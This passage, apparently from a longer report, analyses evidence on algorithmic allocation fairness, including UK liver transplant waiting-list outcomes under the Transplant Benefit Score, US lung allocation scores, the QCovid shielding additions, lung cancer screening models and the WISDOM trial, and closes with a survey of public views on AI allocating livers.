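Auditors can find that a score is biased without finding anyone who missed out on a liver because of it. Waiting-list records come closer to showing that harm, because they cover everyone who joined the list before the Transplant Benefit Score came into use on 20 March 2018 and everyone who joined afterwards. The fullest set of records is in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025.

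### What else changed

The biggest problem for a before-and-after comparison here is that a national queue replaced local ones on the same day that a computer's score replaced doctors' rankings. No centre tried one change without the other. Of the livers from brain-dead donors that went to adults on the ordinary list, 74% stayed in the donor's zone in the last year of the old system, compared with 22% a year later.

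So even if the reform reduced deaths, the score may not be the reason. In NHSBT's 2013 simulations, a national list ranked by need alone reduced deaths as much as one ranked by benefit.

The supply of livers also changed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025), transplants from brain-dead donors peaked at 813 in 2017/18, the last year of the old rules, and had fallen to 561 by 2024/25. Over the same period, transplants from donors whose hearts had stopped, for which the score doesn't rank patients, rose from 200 to 313. New machines that pump fluid through the organ probably helped, since surgeons used them, or a similar technique inside the donor's body, for 93% of these livers in 2024/25.

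The list had 584 active patients in March 2016, 359 in March 2018 and 662 in March 2025. The 2018 count came eleven days after the scheme began, too soon for the new ranking to have caused much of the drop, so the list was already unusually short when the scheme began.

During the pandemic, from 27 March to 9 July 2020, centres could give a liver to any urgent patient instead of the named patient. The following winter, four of the seven centres temporarily closed to adult transplants, and centres suspended their non-urgent patients until April 2021.

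The rule was also revised in October 2022, and in May 2023 NHSBT switched off the hospital-stay term for patients without cancer. That term had made people in hospital appear to be at lower risk than they were.

### Deaths on the list

Allen and colleagues compared the first two years of the scheme with the period before it. Mortality on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), patients survived longer from the day they joined the list (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant was no worse. The p-values rule out chance, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the score rather than from national sharing or a short list. Some of the authors sit on the committees that run the scheme. The two years also end just as the pandemic begins.

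The monitoring review continues the series but leaves out people who joined the waiting list in 2017/18, many of whom waited under both sets of rules. The first column of percentages below gives the share of patients who died or whom doctors removed because they had become too ill.

| Joined the list | Died or became too ill within a year | Had a transplant within a year | Still on the list after a year |
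|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | 71% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

Of the patients who joined in the three earlier years combined, 10.9% died or became too ill within a year. The figure was 7.1% for those who joined in the first two years of the scheme and 8.7% for those who joined from March 2021 onwards. With two years of follow-up, more of the improvement disappears. The rate was 12.9% before the scheme, 9.0% for its first two years, and 11.8% for those who joined between March 2021 and September 2023.

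This does not show that the scheme stopped working, because conditions changed. A short waiting list and a good supply of livers made the first two years look better, while the later years had a long list and a poor supply. Keeping one-year deaths below the old level with nearly a third fewer livers from brain-dead donors is arguably a better result than the early fall, though extra livers from other donors made up some of the difference. Access was also improving before the scheme began. The share of patients who had a transplant within three months of joining the list rose from 34% to 49% between 2014/15 and 2016/17, and then only to 52% in the scheme's first year.

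Survival one year after surgery barely changed. In the last year of the old rules, 94.6% of adults who received a first liver from a brain-dead donor were alive a year later. Since then the figure has ranged from 93.7% to 97.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.53). But one-year survival is a weak test of a score that ranks people by their predicted survival over five years. The median time that livers spent without a blood supply, in transit or storage, rose from 8.5 to 9.1 hours in the first year of the new rules.

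### Where cancer patients got their livers

HCC patients remained in the transplant figures, though they should have almost vanished if centres had simply followed the original score, which ranked them too low. The table covers adults on the ordinary list, including patients whose tumours had shrunk with treatment.

| HCC patients as a share of | 2017/18 | 2018/19 | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
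|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People joining the list | 20% | 20% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| Recipients, brain-dead donors | 17% | 12% | 9% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Recipients, donors whose hearts had stopped | 29% | 49% | 40% | 35% | 31% | 28% |
| All recipients | 20% | 21% | 18% | 19% | 19% | 18% |

Cancer patients' share of the livers that the score controls fell by nearly a third in one year and later halved, while their share of the livers that centres control rose from 29% to 49%. The bottom row barely changes and stays close to the share of cancer patients among people joining the list. Doctors seem to have noticed quickly that their cancer patients weren't getting offers and found them livers from the centre-controlled supply.

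Patients with ordinary chronic liver disease lost out as a result. Their share of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped fell from 66% in 2017/18 to 48% a year later, although they received a few more livers from brain-dead donors.

Many HCC patients also got livers from brain-dead donors despite the score. HCC patients received 77 of these livers in 2018/19, but the computer had named the recipient for only 16. Most of the others came through the fast track, where NHSBT offers a liver to centres after named patients' surgeons have turned it down.

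The October 2022 revision raised cancer patients' scores relative to others. Their share of the offers made to named patients on the scored list rose from about 5% to about 9%. The simulations had suggested a much larger increase, with the share of livers for which an HCC patient ranked first rising from 5% to 15%. The two measures aren't identical, since one donor's liver can lead to several offers. In the latest year, cancer patients' share of offers fell to 7%.

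Yet the HCC share of all transplants from brain-dead donors rose only from 9% in the last full year before the revision to 11% in 2024/25. By then about half of HCC recipients were getting livers offered to them by name, so the revision seems mostly to have given HCC patients first offers in place of fast-track livers. This still has some benefit for patients, because a liver that several surgeons have declined is often worse.

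Adding up the review's quarterly charts shows that 74% of HCC patients who joined the waiting list in 2014–17 had a transplant within a year, compared with 67% of all patients. The figures were 75% and 72% in the first two years of the scheme, and 65% and 60% for those who joined from March 2021. On this measure, cancer patients stayed ahead of the average throughout. Attia and colleagues' finding that they were more likely to die or deteriorate on the list can also be true. But because people worked around the faulty score, the evidence for large harm at the group level is much weaker than the audit of the score alone would suggest.

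### Older and younger patients

In the score's first year, young people, cancer patients and people with PSC all received fewer of the livers it controls, as Martine Walmsley had warned in 2015. Between 2017/18 and 2018/19, the number of livers from brain-dead donors that went to adults aged 26 to 49 fell from 193 to 143, and the number that went to people with PSC fell from 86 to 72, while the total fell only from 635 to 621. The PSC share later recovered, to 13% in 2024/25.

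People aged 60 or over received 33% of these livers under the old rules, 39% in the first year of the scheme and 44% in 2022/23, the year of the revision. The typical age of people joining the list didn't change, so the shift came from what happened to patients after they joined. The rise around the revision is in the same direction as the simulations, which had predicted more livers for people in their sixties.

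Again, livers from donors whose hearts had stopped made up part of the loss. Adults aged 26 to 49 received 18% of these livers in 2017/18 and 30% in 2024/25. Their share of livers from both kinds of donor fell from 28% to 23% in the first year and had recovered to 27% by 2024/25.

Unlike the shares, the review's quarterly charts show what happened to people who joined the list. The table below adds up the charts' figures for two age groups, leaving out the first year of the pandemic.

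| | Joined 2014–17 | Joined 2018–20 | Joined March 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transplant within a year** | | | |
| Aged 60 or over | 69% | 80% | 70% |
| Aged 25 to 39 | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| **Died or became too ill within a year** | | | |
| Aged 60 or over | 14% | 8% | 9% |
| Aged 25 to 39 | 6% | 6% | 8% |

Before the scheme, older patients were more than twice as likely as younger ones to die or become too ill in their first year on the list. The two groups now have nearly the same risk, almost entirely because the risk for older patients fell by more than a third. The small rise for younger patients, from 6% to 8%, could be due to chance, since it is based on about 20 people before and 35 after.

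By contrast, the gap in transplants widened from 6 percentage points to 20. Of the younger patients who joined the list from March 2021, 35% were still on it a year later, compared with 18% of the older patients.

### The 156-day gap

Most public discussion has used a different figure. BBC News reported in August 2023 that younger people were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. It also reported in the same story that before the algorithm, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than the over-60s.

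The source of the number is unclear. The story attributes it only to "figures", and TechInformed, a technology news site that repeated it, calls them NHS figures. NHSBT's monitoring review gives waiting times by diagnosis, centre and blood group but not by age, so the gap can't be checked against it. The age range is also unclear. The "before" figure is for ages 26 to 39, but in *BBC report on liver transplant waiting list*, the Children's Liver Disease Foundation told worried families that "young people" in the report meant adults aged 26 to 49.

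TechInformed added that the gap had widened to "over 200 days", which contradicts the 156 in its own article. Somebody may have mistaken the younger patients' wait for the gap. The BBC's headline said that young people wait four times longer. If that is literally true and the gap is 156 days, the over-60s wait 52 days and younger patients wait 208. But the headline could also mean that the gap had grown about fourfold, from 40 days to 156.

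If the first reading is right, younger patients' waits rose by about 36 days, from 172 to 208, while older patients' fell by about 80, from 132 to 52, so most of the wider gap would come from older people getting livers sooner. That fits the table above reasonably well for the first two years, when younger patients' chances of a transplant held steady, but not for the years since 2021, when those chances fell.

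An average wait also depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose ten people join the list on the same day, the four sickest get livers after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other six are still waiting a year later. The median wait is 25 days among those who had a transplant, but more than a year among all ten. NHSBT publishes both kinds of figure. The median wait was 58 days among people who received a liver from a brain-dead donor in 2023/24, and 144 days among all adults who joined the list between April 2022 and March 2024. The BBC doesn't say which kind of figure it used.

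Waits by diagnosis and blood group also count only recipients, so the same caution applies. Waits have become more equal across blood groups. In 2017/18 the median wait for a liver from a brain-dead donor was 114 days for recipients with type O blood and 40 for those with type A. In 2024/25 it was 58 and 56. Patients with variant syndromes, who have their own queue, had the longest median waits, at 187 days before the scheme, 570 in 2022/23 and 295 in 2024/25.

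Even with a national list, waiting times still depend on where a patient lives. For adults who joined the list between April 2022 and March 2024, the median wait was 53 days in Newcastle and 228 in Birmingham. These figures aren't adjusted for differences between the centres' patients, and they include transplants of livers that centres allocate themselves.

### Equal deaths or equal waits

The two sides of the argument about age mostly agree on the facts but judge fairness differently. Olive McGowan, NHSBT's chief nurse, told the BBC that the aim must be to stop patients dying on the list and to "transplant those who are most in need", and the scheme did well by that test. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, wanted younger patients to have the same opportunity as other age groups, and the scheme made things worse in that respect.

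An allocator cannot give two groups both equal waits and equal death rates when their risks differ. Suppose older patients have a 2% chance of dying each month on the list and younger patients have a 1% chance. If everyone waits six months, about 11% of the older patients and 6% of the younger ones die. The allocator has to halve the older group's wait to three months to bring its death rate down to 6%. This is the theory's conflict between equal outcomes and equal treatment, with waiting time in place of error rates.

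Equal deaths is the easier of the two to defend, because a death is worse than a delay. But it leaves out some of what happens to the younger group. The review follows patients for one or two years, and some young people wait much longer. The BBC interviewed Shona McFadyen, then 30, who had spent almost four years on the list. Heaton said that patients like her deteriorate as they wait, which lowers the chance that a transplant will succeed. The review's figures can't be used to test this, because they break down survival after transplant by diagnosis, blood group and centre but not by age.

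Equal death rates also do not reflect how many years of life each patient stands to lose. A committee that counted those years, as Walmsley did in objecting to the five-year cap, would judge the same figures differently.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, accepted in its 2023 response to the BBC story that the algorithm appeared to be saving more lives. It asked NHSBT to explain how the scheme accounts for people with rare diseases or several liver conditions. A comparison by age doesn't show this either.

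### American lungs, with diagnosis inside the score

The US made a similar change for lungs thirteen years before the UK did for livers. Until May 2005 it ranked patients mostly by how long they had waited. The Lung Allocation Score replaced waiting time with predicted survival over the next year:

raw score = expected days alive after a transplant − 2 × expected days alive without one

The result was rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Subtracting the second term twice gives need more weight than survival after the operation. Someone who can expect to live 200 of the next 365 days without a transplant and 300 with one has a raw score of −100, which rescales to about 58. Someone who can expect 350 days without one and 330 with one scores about 33.

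The models sorted patients into four diagnosis groups. Group A had obstructive diseases such as emphysema, group B had pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), group C had cystic fibrosis, and group D had restrictive diseases such as pulmonary fibrosis. As in the UK liver score, a patient's diagnosis affected the prediction but did not fully determine it.

The change shifted many lungs from some disease groups to others. People with emphysema can live for years with very poor breathing, whereas pulmonary fibrosis often kills quickly. Under the old queue, group A was the largest group of recipients because its patients survived long enough to reach the front. Under the score, group D overtook it and came to receive more than half of all lungs. Judged only by shares, people with emphysema lost out, but the old queue had favoured them because they could survive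 a long wait.

Deaths on the waiting list fell after 2005, but patients with pulmonary hypertension gained the least. They typically die when the right side of the heart fails under the strain. The original score relied mainly on measures of breathing and oxygen, which can look acceptable until late in the disease, so it understated their risk, as MELD does for HCC patients. At first, doctors could request an exception that gave a high score to patients whose heart measurements had become dangerous. In 2015 the US added some of those measurements to the score itself, including the pressure in the veins near the heart and the amount of blood the heart pumps.

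In March 2023 the Composite Allocation Score replaced the Lung Allocation Score. It gives 25% of the points for urgency, which no longer counts double, and 25% for survival after transplant, which it now predicts over five years instead of one. Another 25% is for children and previous living donors, with most of it for children. Patients who are hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies can get up to 15%, and the remaining 10% depends on how easily the lungs can reach the patient.

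The new US lung score gives explicit points for fairness between groups, whereas the UK liver score relies mostly on its predictions to produce fairness. But soon after the change, patients with type O blood were getting fewer lungs than expected because the points for blood type were too low. The US raised those points in September 2023, less than seven months after the launch, while the UK took four and a half years to revise its score for cancer patients.

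## Shielding and screening: national programmes and a randomised trial

Public health programmes cover far more people than organ waiting lists, where several changes usually happen at once. In 2021 England used a prediction model to add people to its COVID-19 shielding list, which doctors had based on specific diseases. American researchers have compared two ways of choosing which smokers to scan for lung cancer. A large randomised trial, WISDOM, has tested breast screening based on individual risk, and a similar European trial is due to report in 2027.

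### England's shielding list

In March 2020 the government asked the people most at risk from COVID-19 to shield, which meant staying at home and avoiding all face-to-face contact. An expert group named the qualifying conditions, such as an organ transplant, some cancers and cystic fibrosis. The NHS searched its records for patients with those conditions, and doctors could add others. The list included about 2.2 million people in England.

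The chief medical officer also commissioned a prediction model, QCovid. Clift, Coupland and colleagues fitted it to the records of 6.1 million adults, 4,384 of whom died of COVID-19 between 24 January and 30 April 2020 (*Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, 2020). The model estimates a person's chance of catching the virus and dying of it within 97 days. Its inputs include age, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI), neighbourhood deprivation, and several dozen illnesses and medicines. It uses separate equations for men and women.

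They tested it on 2.2 million patients from other GP practices, where its concordance index was 0.93 for both sexes. The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 76% of the deaths.

Much of the model's accuracy comes from age. In the data used to fit the model, people aged 80 or over made up 6% of adults and 62% of deaths. In the test data, the 6% whom the model rated riskiest accounted for 79% of deaths. People aged 70 or over made up 16% of adults and 82% of deaths in the fitting data, while the model's riskiest 16% accounted for 92% of deaths in the test data. The comparison is rough because the two sets of patients are different, but selecting people by age alone captures most of the share of deaths that the model does. Clift and colleagues also found that the model ranked people less accurately within a single age band.

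The disease list looks worse by comparison. The table shows how many of the people with each condition were in the riskiest 5% of the test data.

| Condition | On the original list? | Share in the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | No | 90% |
| Stage 4 kidney disease | No | 69% |
| Heart failure | No | 59% |
| Blood cancer | Yes | 30% |
| Organ transplant | Yes | 25% |

These differences don't all show that the experts were wrong. People with dementia are mostly very old, and many lived in care homes, whose residents accounted for 24% of the deaths. QCovid predicts the combined risk of catching the virus and dying of it, so care-home outbreaks raise the estimated risk associated with dementia. Many transplant recipients were shielding for the last weeks of the study, which would have prevented some deaths and made their risk look lower than it was. Clift and colleagues warn about this.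 The pneumonia model had the same problem with asthma patients.

### Whom the model added

In February 2021 the NHS ran the model on its records and added people to the list. NHS England told doctors that this was a precaution and that the new patients would be vaccinated at the top of the sixth priority group. That put them behind everyone aged 65 or over and everyone on the original list, but ahead of healthy people in their early sixties. The programme added people the disease rule had missed but did not remove those it had included despite a low predicted risk, so a transplant recipient with a low predicted risk stayed on the list.

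The Office for National Statistics put the number of additions at 1.5 million, which made the list about 70% longer. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that about 683,000 of them were over 70 and already eligible for a vaccine because of their age, so roughly 850,000 younger people moved up the queue. Of these, 275,000 were under 40.

Those 275,000 seem odd because only about ten of the 108,652 people in the riskiest 5% of the test data were under 40. The programme must also have counted relative risk, which compares a person's risk with that of a white person of the same age and sex who has a BMI of 25, average deprivation and no illnesses.

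Absolute and relative risk can rank patients differently, as two examples from Clift and colleagues show. A 55-year-old Black African man with type 2 diabetes had a 1 in 913 chance of catching the virus and dying, about 11 times the risk of his healthy white counterpart. A 30-year-old white woman with Down's syndrome and a BMI of 40 had a lower chance, 1 in 4,184, but it was 60 times that of her healthy white counterpart.

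In the test data, the 5% of people with the highest relative risk accounted for 51% of deaths, compared with 76% for the 5% with the highest absolute risk. But ranking by relative risk favours younger people, who stand to lose more years of life, so the choice between the two measures resembles the one about the five-year cap in the liver score.

The 5% of people with the highest absolute risk included 12.9% of Black Caribbean people, 5.1% of white people, 5.0% of Black African people and 2.0% of Chinese people. These shares roughly follow the death rates in the data used to fit the model. Black Caribbean people died at 2.9 times the rate of white people and were 2.5 times as likely to be in the top 5%. Black African people died at about the same rate as white people, partly because they were younger on average.

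### Blank records and uncertain benefits

One criticism of the programme was how it filled gaps in people's records. In the original data, GP records lacked ethnicity for 19% of adults and BMI for 15%. Clift and colleagues estimated each missing value several times from the rest of the patient's data, which works well for fitting a model, but a national programme that has to write to people needs a single value for each blank.

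Replacing a missing BMI with a cautious value, such as one in the obese range, raises the predicted risk of everyone whose GP has never weighed them. Yet people with no BMI on record died at about half the average rate, presumably because most were young and rarely saw a doctor. A cautious default would therefore put some healthy people on the list, a systematic bias in their favour.

It is also unclear how much shielding helped. The government introduced it in an emergency, for everyone on the list at once, so there was no control group. Shielded people were already sicker than everyone else, so simply comparing death rates would make shielding look harmful even if it worked. This matters little for the people QCovid added, because the advice to shield ended on 1 April 2021, about six weeks after they joined the list. They mainly gained an earlier vaccine, and the evidence for vaccines is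 much better.

### Which smokers to scan for lung cancer

Since 2013 the US Preventive Services Task Force has advised yearly CT scans for heavy smokers. Its 2021 rule covers people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Twenty pack-years is equivalent to a pack a day for 20 years or half a pack a day for 40.

This is a group rule, but it sorts people by age and smoking, not diagnosis. Choi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, compared the rule with PLCOm2012, a model with 11 inputs, including race, education and smoking history. They used data on 105,261 current and former smokers from California and Hawaii who had joined a study in the 1990s, and set the model's cut-off so that it chose the same number of people as the rule.

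| | Black | Japanese American | Latino | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers within six years | 432 | 315 | 159 | 125 | 433 |
| People eligible, age and smoking rule | 4,115 | 6,932 | 3,360 | 2,104 | 8,771 |
| People eligible, model | 6,879 | 5,837 | 2,549 | 2,071 | 7,948 |
| Eligible people per cancer, rule | 10 | 22 | 21 | 17 | 20 |
| Eligible people per cancer, model | 16 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

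Under the rule, Black smokers got about half as many places as white smokers, relative to the number of cancers in each group. The model closed most of that gap. It also found about 140 more cancers with the same number of scans, since 67% of the people who developed lung cancer were eligible under the model, compared with 58% under the rule.

The table also shows why comparing only the share of each group that qualified is misleading. Under the rule, 16% of Latino smokers qualified, against 30% of white smokers. But Latino smokers had smoked much less and developed half as many cancers per person, so they had slightly more screening places per cancer than white smokers.

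The model that did so well was a modified version of PLCOm2012. The original underestimated the risk of Japanese American, Latino and Native Hawaiian smokers, and it made the gap between white smokers and both Latino and Native Hawaiian smokers wider than it was under the rule. Choi and colleagues therefore re-estimated the effect of race, using the same people on whom they then compared the two methods. A health system that adopted the published model unchanged would have got the worse result. Dropping race altogether would have caused a different problem. In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, removing race from another lung screening model cut the number of eligible Black smokers by 39%.

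### A better group rule

Much of the trouble with the task force's rule comes from pack-years. In Choi and colleagues' data, Black and white smokers had smoked for about the same time (24 and 23 years on average), but Black smokers had smoked fewer cigarettes a day (12.5 against 17.6). They therefore reached 20 pack-years less often, even though more of them got lung cancer.

An obvious remedy is to count years of smoking and ignore packs. Smeltzer, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Smoking Requirements for Lung Screening to Address Health Disparities*, tested this on 29,751 people in and around the Mississippi Delta whose scans, done for other reasons, had shown a spot on the lung. Replacing 20 pack-years with 20 years of smoking raised the number eligible by 28% and the number of eligible people with cancer by 17%. Of the Black people who had lung cancer, 37% were eligible under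 the old rule and 49% under the new one. For everyone else with lung cancer, the share rose from 46% to 52%, so the gap shrank from about 8 percentage points to 3.

The new rule needed no model and no information about race. It was slightly less efficient, with 5.6 eligible people for each cancer instead of 5.1. The patients already had a suspicious spot, so the cancer rates are far higher than they would be in a screening programme.

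### Deaths averted, and what equality would take

The age and smoking rule had already become more generous in 2021, but the gap between white and Black people remained. Landy, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Using Prediction Models to Reduce Persistent Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, estimated how many years of life scanning could add for all American smokers, and what share of those years each rule would capture. The 2013 rule would capture 48% for white people and 33% for Black people. The draft of the 2021 rule would capture 65% and 49%, so both groups gained but the gap grew slightly, from 15 to 16 percentage points.

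Landy and colleagues then kept the new rule and added anyone for whom the LYFS-CT model predicted a large benefit. The gap between Black and white people fell to 1.2 points, but the gaps for Hispanic and Asian Americans barely changed. Like England's shielding programme, this approach only adds people, so some of the improvement comes from doing more scans. LYFS-CT also supplied the estimates of life gained, so the evaluation was not fully independent of the model.

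Young, Katki and colleagues (2025), in *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups*, calculated the cut-offs a committee would need if it required equal results for every group. A single cut-off of 16.2 days of life gained per person would capture 60% of the available life-years for Black smokers, 54% for white, 35% for Asian and 26% for Hispanic smokers. To capture 65% in every group, the cut-off would have to be 13.8 days for Black smokers, 12.6 for white, 7.3 for Asian and 6.5 for Hispanic smokers.

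So a white smoker would get a scan and a Black smoker would not, even if both stood to gain 13 days of life. Programmes would also have to scan 285 Hispanic smokers to gain ten years of life, compared with 138 Black smokers, and everyone scanned risks a false alarm. Young and colleagues think guideline committees should choose between the two aims and state their choice.

The case for models is weaker on deaths prevented than these results suggest. Zhong, Sidorenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Lung Cancer Screening Selection*, applied three age and smoking rules and five models to 139,120 Dutch adults, 218 of whom developed lung cancer within five years. If everyone eligible had attended screening, the rules would have prevented an estimated 17 to 26 deaths and the models 12 to 23.

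The task force's 2021 rule captured the most cancers, 92, but it would have scanned 6,295 people. The best model captured 85 with 4,315 people, about a third fewer. The advantage shrank when the numbers scanned were close. The narrowest rule chose 2,161 people and captured 62 cancers, while PLCOm2012 chose 2,372 and captured 73. The estimates of deaths assume that scanning works as well for people chosen by a model as it did in an earlier trial, and the comparison has no breakdown by race.

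Every method missed more than half of the cancers. Ten per cent of them were in people who had never smoked, whom no method selected.

### The WISDOM trial

All of these comparisons are calculations of who would have qualified. WISDOM is the only study here that randomly assigned people to a method and tracked the results. In *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues enrolled American women aged 40 to 74 who had never had breast cancer. They randomised 28,372 of them, about half to annual mammograms and half to a schedule based on individual risk, and followed them for a median of 5.1 years.

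Women in the risk-based group received a kit to test nine genes that raise the risk of breast cancer, along with a score built from around a hundred small genetic variants. The researchers combined these with an existing risk model that includes age, race, breast density and family history. Each woman then got one of four recommendations:

- Highest risk (2% of women): a scan every six months, alternating mammograms and MRI.
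- Elevated risk (8%): a mammogram every year and advice on reducing the risk.
- Average risk (63%): a mammogram every two years.
- Lowest risk (27%), all in their forties: no screening until they turned 50 or their risk rose.

The trial mainly tested safety, so Esserman and colleagues counted cancers found at stage IIB or later, when the tumour is large or has usually spread to nearby lymph nodes. The risk-based group had 21 and the annual group had 31, or 30 and 48 per 100,000 women a year. The rate was 18 lower in the risk-based group, with a confidence interval from 40 lower to 4 higher.

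The investigators had decided in advance to call risk-based screening safe if it was shown to cause fewer than 50 extra late cancers per 100,000 women a year. That was a very loose standard, since the annual group's rate turned out to be 48 and a doubling might have passed, but the result would have met a much stricter one. *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025), a press article from the trial's coordinating university, went further and said the approach can lower the chance of advanced cancer. The interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish that.

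Biopsies were the second main outcome because most turn out to be unnecessary, and researchers hoped that scanning low-risk women less would reduce the number. The risk-based group had 1,029 biopsies and the annual group had 943. The risk-based group also had about 50% more MRI scans.

The most serious weakness of WISDOM is that the women did not follow the screening advice they were given. The trial recorded 0.47 mammograms per woman per year in the annual group, when there should have been about one, and 0.43 in the risk-based group. Some scans probably went unreported, but the trial mostly compared two groups of women who were having mammograms at nearly the same rate. It is good evidence that *advising* women according to risk is safe, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if low-risk women actually stopped having scans.

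Esserman and colleagues also stress that no late-stage cancers occurred among the women at highest risk, but there were only 291 of these women. Given their rate of invasive cancer and the trial's usual share of cancers found at a late stage, one would expect two or three late-stage cancers in a group this size, and there would be none by chance about one time in twelve.

Among the women who carried one of the most dangerous gene variants, 30% reported no family history of breast cancer. A group rule that offered genetic tests only to women with affected relatives would have missed them.

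### Race in WISDOM

The main results do not break down cancers by race or ethnicity, and the trial was hardly large enough for such a breakdown. Of the women randomised, 77% were white, 9% Hispanic, 6% Black and 4% Asian. The 1,615 Black women would be expected to have about four late-stage cancers at the annual group's rate, and perhaps eight at twice that rate.

This is a pity, because the earlier breast cancer comparison found that a model without race made its biggest errors for Black women. WISDOM's model included race, but scores based on small genetic variants tend to work less well for people without European ancestry, who are scarce in the studies used to produce those scores. The next version of the trial is to use ancestry-based risk assessment, according to PcMED Project's *RCT Results*.

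### How far this carries over to organs

WISDOM compared individual prediction with one schedule for everybody, not with a disease-group rule, and none of the women had a diagnosis to be grouped by. A uniform schedule is equivalent to allocating livers by lottery or by a plain queue. The trial can support the claim that sorting people by risk is no worse than treating them all alike, but not that it is fairer than sorting them by disease.

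The shielding and screening programmes could also correct a group rule by adding people to it. Putting 850,000 people higher in the vaccine queue used less than a week's supply, so it delayed everybody behind them by a few days. An over-cautious guess about someone's BMI used one early dose. With livers, moving one patient to the top of the list pushes somebody else down, and a guess that wrongly favours one patient can lead to another's death.

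The comparison by Choi and colleagues is the closest match to organ allocation because it held the number of screening places fixed. Under the model, 2,764 more Black smokers became eligible and 2,762 fewer people from the other groups did. The share of cancers that occurred among eligible people still rose in all five groups, including the four that lost places, because the model predicted risk better within each group. This is encouraging for liver allocation, where, in theory, much of the gain also comes from choosing better among patients with the same diagnosis. However, a patient who loses a liver loses far more than someone who loses a scan that would probably have found nothing, even if the liver goes to a patient who needs it more.

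Prediction is also easier in these programmes. QCovid was fitted to data on 4,384 deaths, collected before any vaccine existed to cut records short. The part of the UK's original liver waiting-list model that covered cancer patients was fitted to 660 registrations, most of which ended in a transplant. Lung screening models can assume that a scan reduces everyone's risk of death by the same proportion, but a liver score needs a second model of survival after the transplant.

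A randomised trial of liver allocation would be possible, but it would need a different design from WISDOM's. The WISDOM researchers could randomise individual women because one woman's mammogram doesn't affect another's. Patients on a waiting list compete for the same organs, so a liver trial would have to randomise the livers, ranking the list by one rule for half of the donors and by another for the rest. The groups would still overlap, since a patient passed over under one rule could later receive a liver under the other.

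## Surveys, patient consultation and the 2025 review of the UK scheme

A trial that randomised livers could show how many people die under each ranking rule and how long the others live, but not which of those results matters more. In March 2025 the charity British Liver Trust helped NHSBT consult patients about that question. The charity's *Your voice matters* (2025) introduced the consultation, and its explainer warned patients that ranking by need, utility and benefit "would each pick a different person". Three invented patients who could all use the same liver show why.

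| | Expected years alive in the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Patient B | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Patient C | 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Ranking by need gives the liver to A, who would die soonest without it. Ranking by utility gives it to B, who would live longest after the transplant, and ranking by benefit gives it to C, who would gain the most years from it. More records would make these predictions more accurate, but somebody would still have to choose between need, utility and benefit.

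None of the columns covers how long each person has waited or how ill they feel while waiting. The British Liver Trust told patients that the scheme mostly ignores waiting time because research shows that using it doesn't help to meet any of the three goals. That is true, but none of those goals is about equal access.

A survey can gather opinions on these choices from a sample of the public, who pay for the NHS and donate the organs, but most respondents have never thought about liver allocation before. A consultation gathers the views of people who know what the waiting list is like, but it includes only those who choose to take part and leaves out patients who died waiting.

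### Would the public let a computer choose?

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 UK adults online for *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*. They had recruited 200 and excluded 28 who failed attention checks. Participants read short explanations of AI and then rated statements on seven-point scales.

About 69% of respondents found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers, compared with 84% for AI in medicine generally. Most expected AI to be less biased (82%) and more consistent (89%) than people. But 73% thought it was less likely to consider the details of a case, and 62% thought it would dehumanise health care. Concern about dehumanisation was the best predictor of who found AI unacceptable.

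The participants also divided 100 points among five qualities that a decision-maker might have. They gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. This ranking may not support choosing a complicated score over a simple one, because people who rank accuracy above interpretability may be assuming that somebody has checked the accuracy. The UK liver score's errors about cancer patients lasted for years partly because the score was hard to interpret.

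The clearest result is that 87% of respondents wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI. The UK score allowed no such override when Sarah Meredith was on the waiting list.

Most participants thought priority should go to patients who were younger, in more urgent need, more likely to survive or likely to gain more years of life. The audits found that the UK score instead favours older patients. Most participants thought sex, social disadvantage and past crimes were irrelevant. Half imagined an AI making the decision and half a committee, but the two groups chose nearly the same factors.

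Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues call their survey a pilot study. They deliberately didn't ask people to choose between AI and a human, because earlier studies had found that people usually prefer the human, and they accept that this may have made the answers more favourable to AI. They ran the survey before ChatGPT became popular, so attitudes may have changed since.

Eighteen participants, about 10%, said they would be less likely to donate if AI allocated livers, which could reduce the supply of organs. Nobody knows whether those 18 would have donated anyway. Donation is already falling. Hits Radio's *Health officials make plea after ‘sharp’ decline in organ donation* reported that the number of deceased donors was 9% lower than a year earlier, and that family consent had fallen from 67% in 2020/21 to 57%. There is no evidence that allocation rules caused this decline, but it gives NHSBT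 more reason to avoid a rule that puts donors off.

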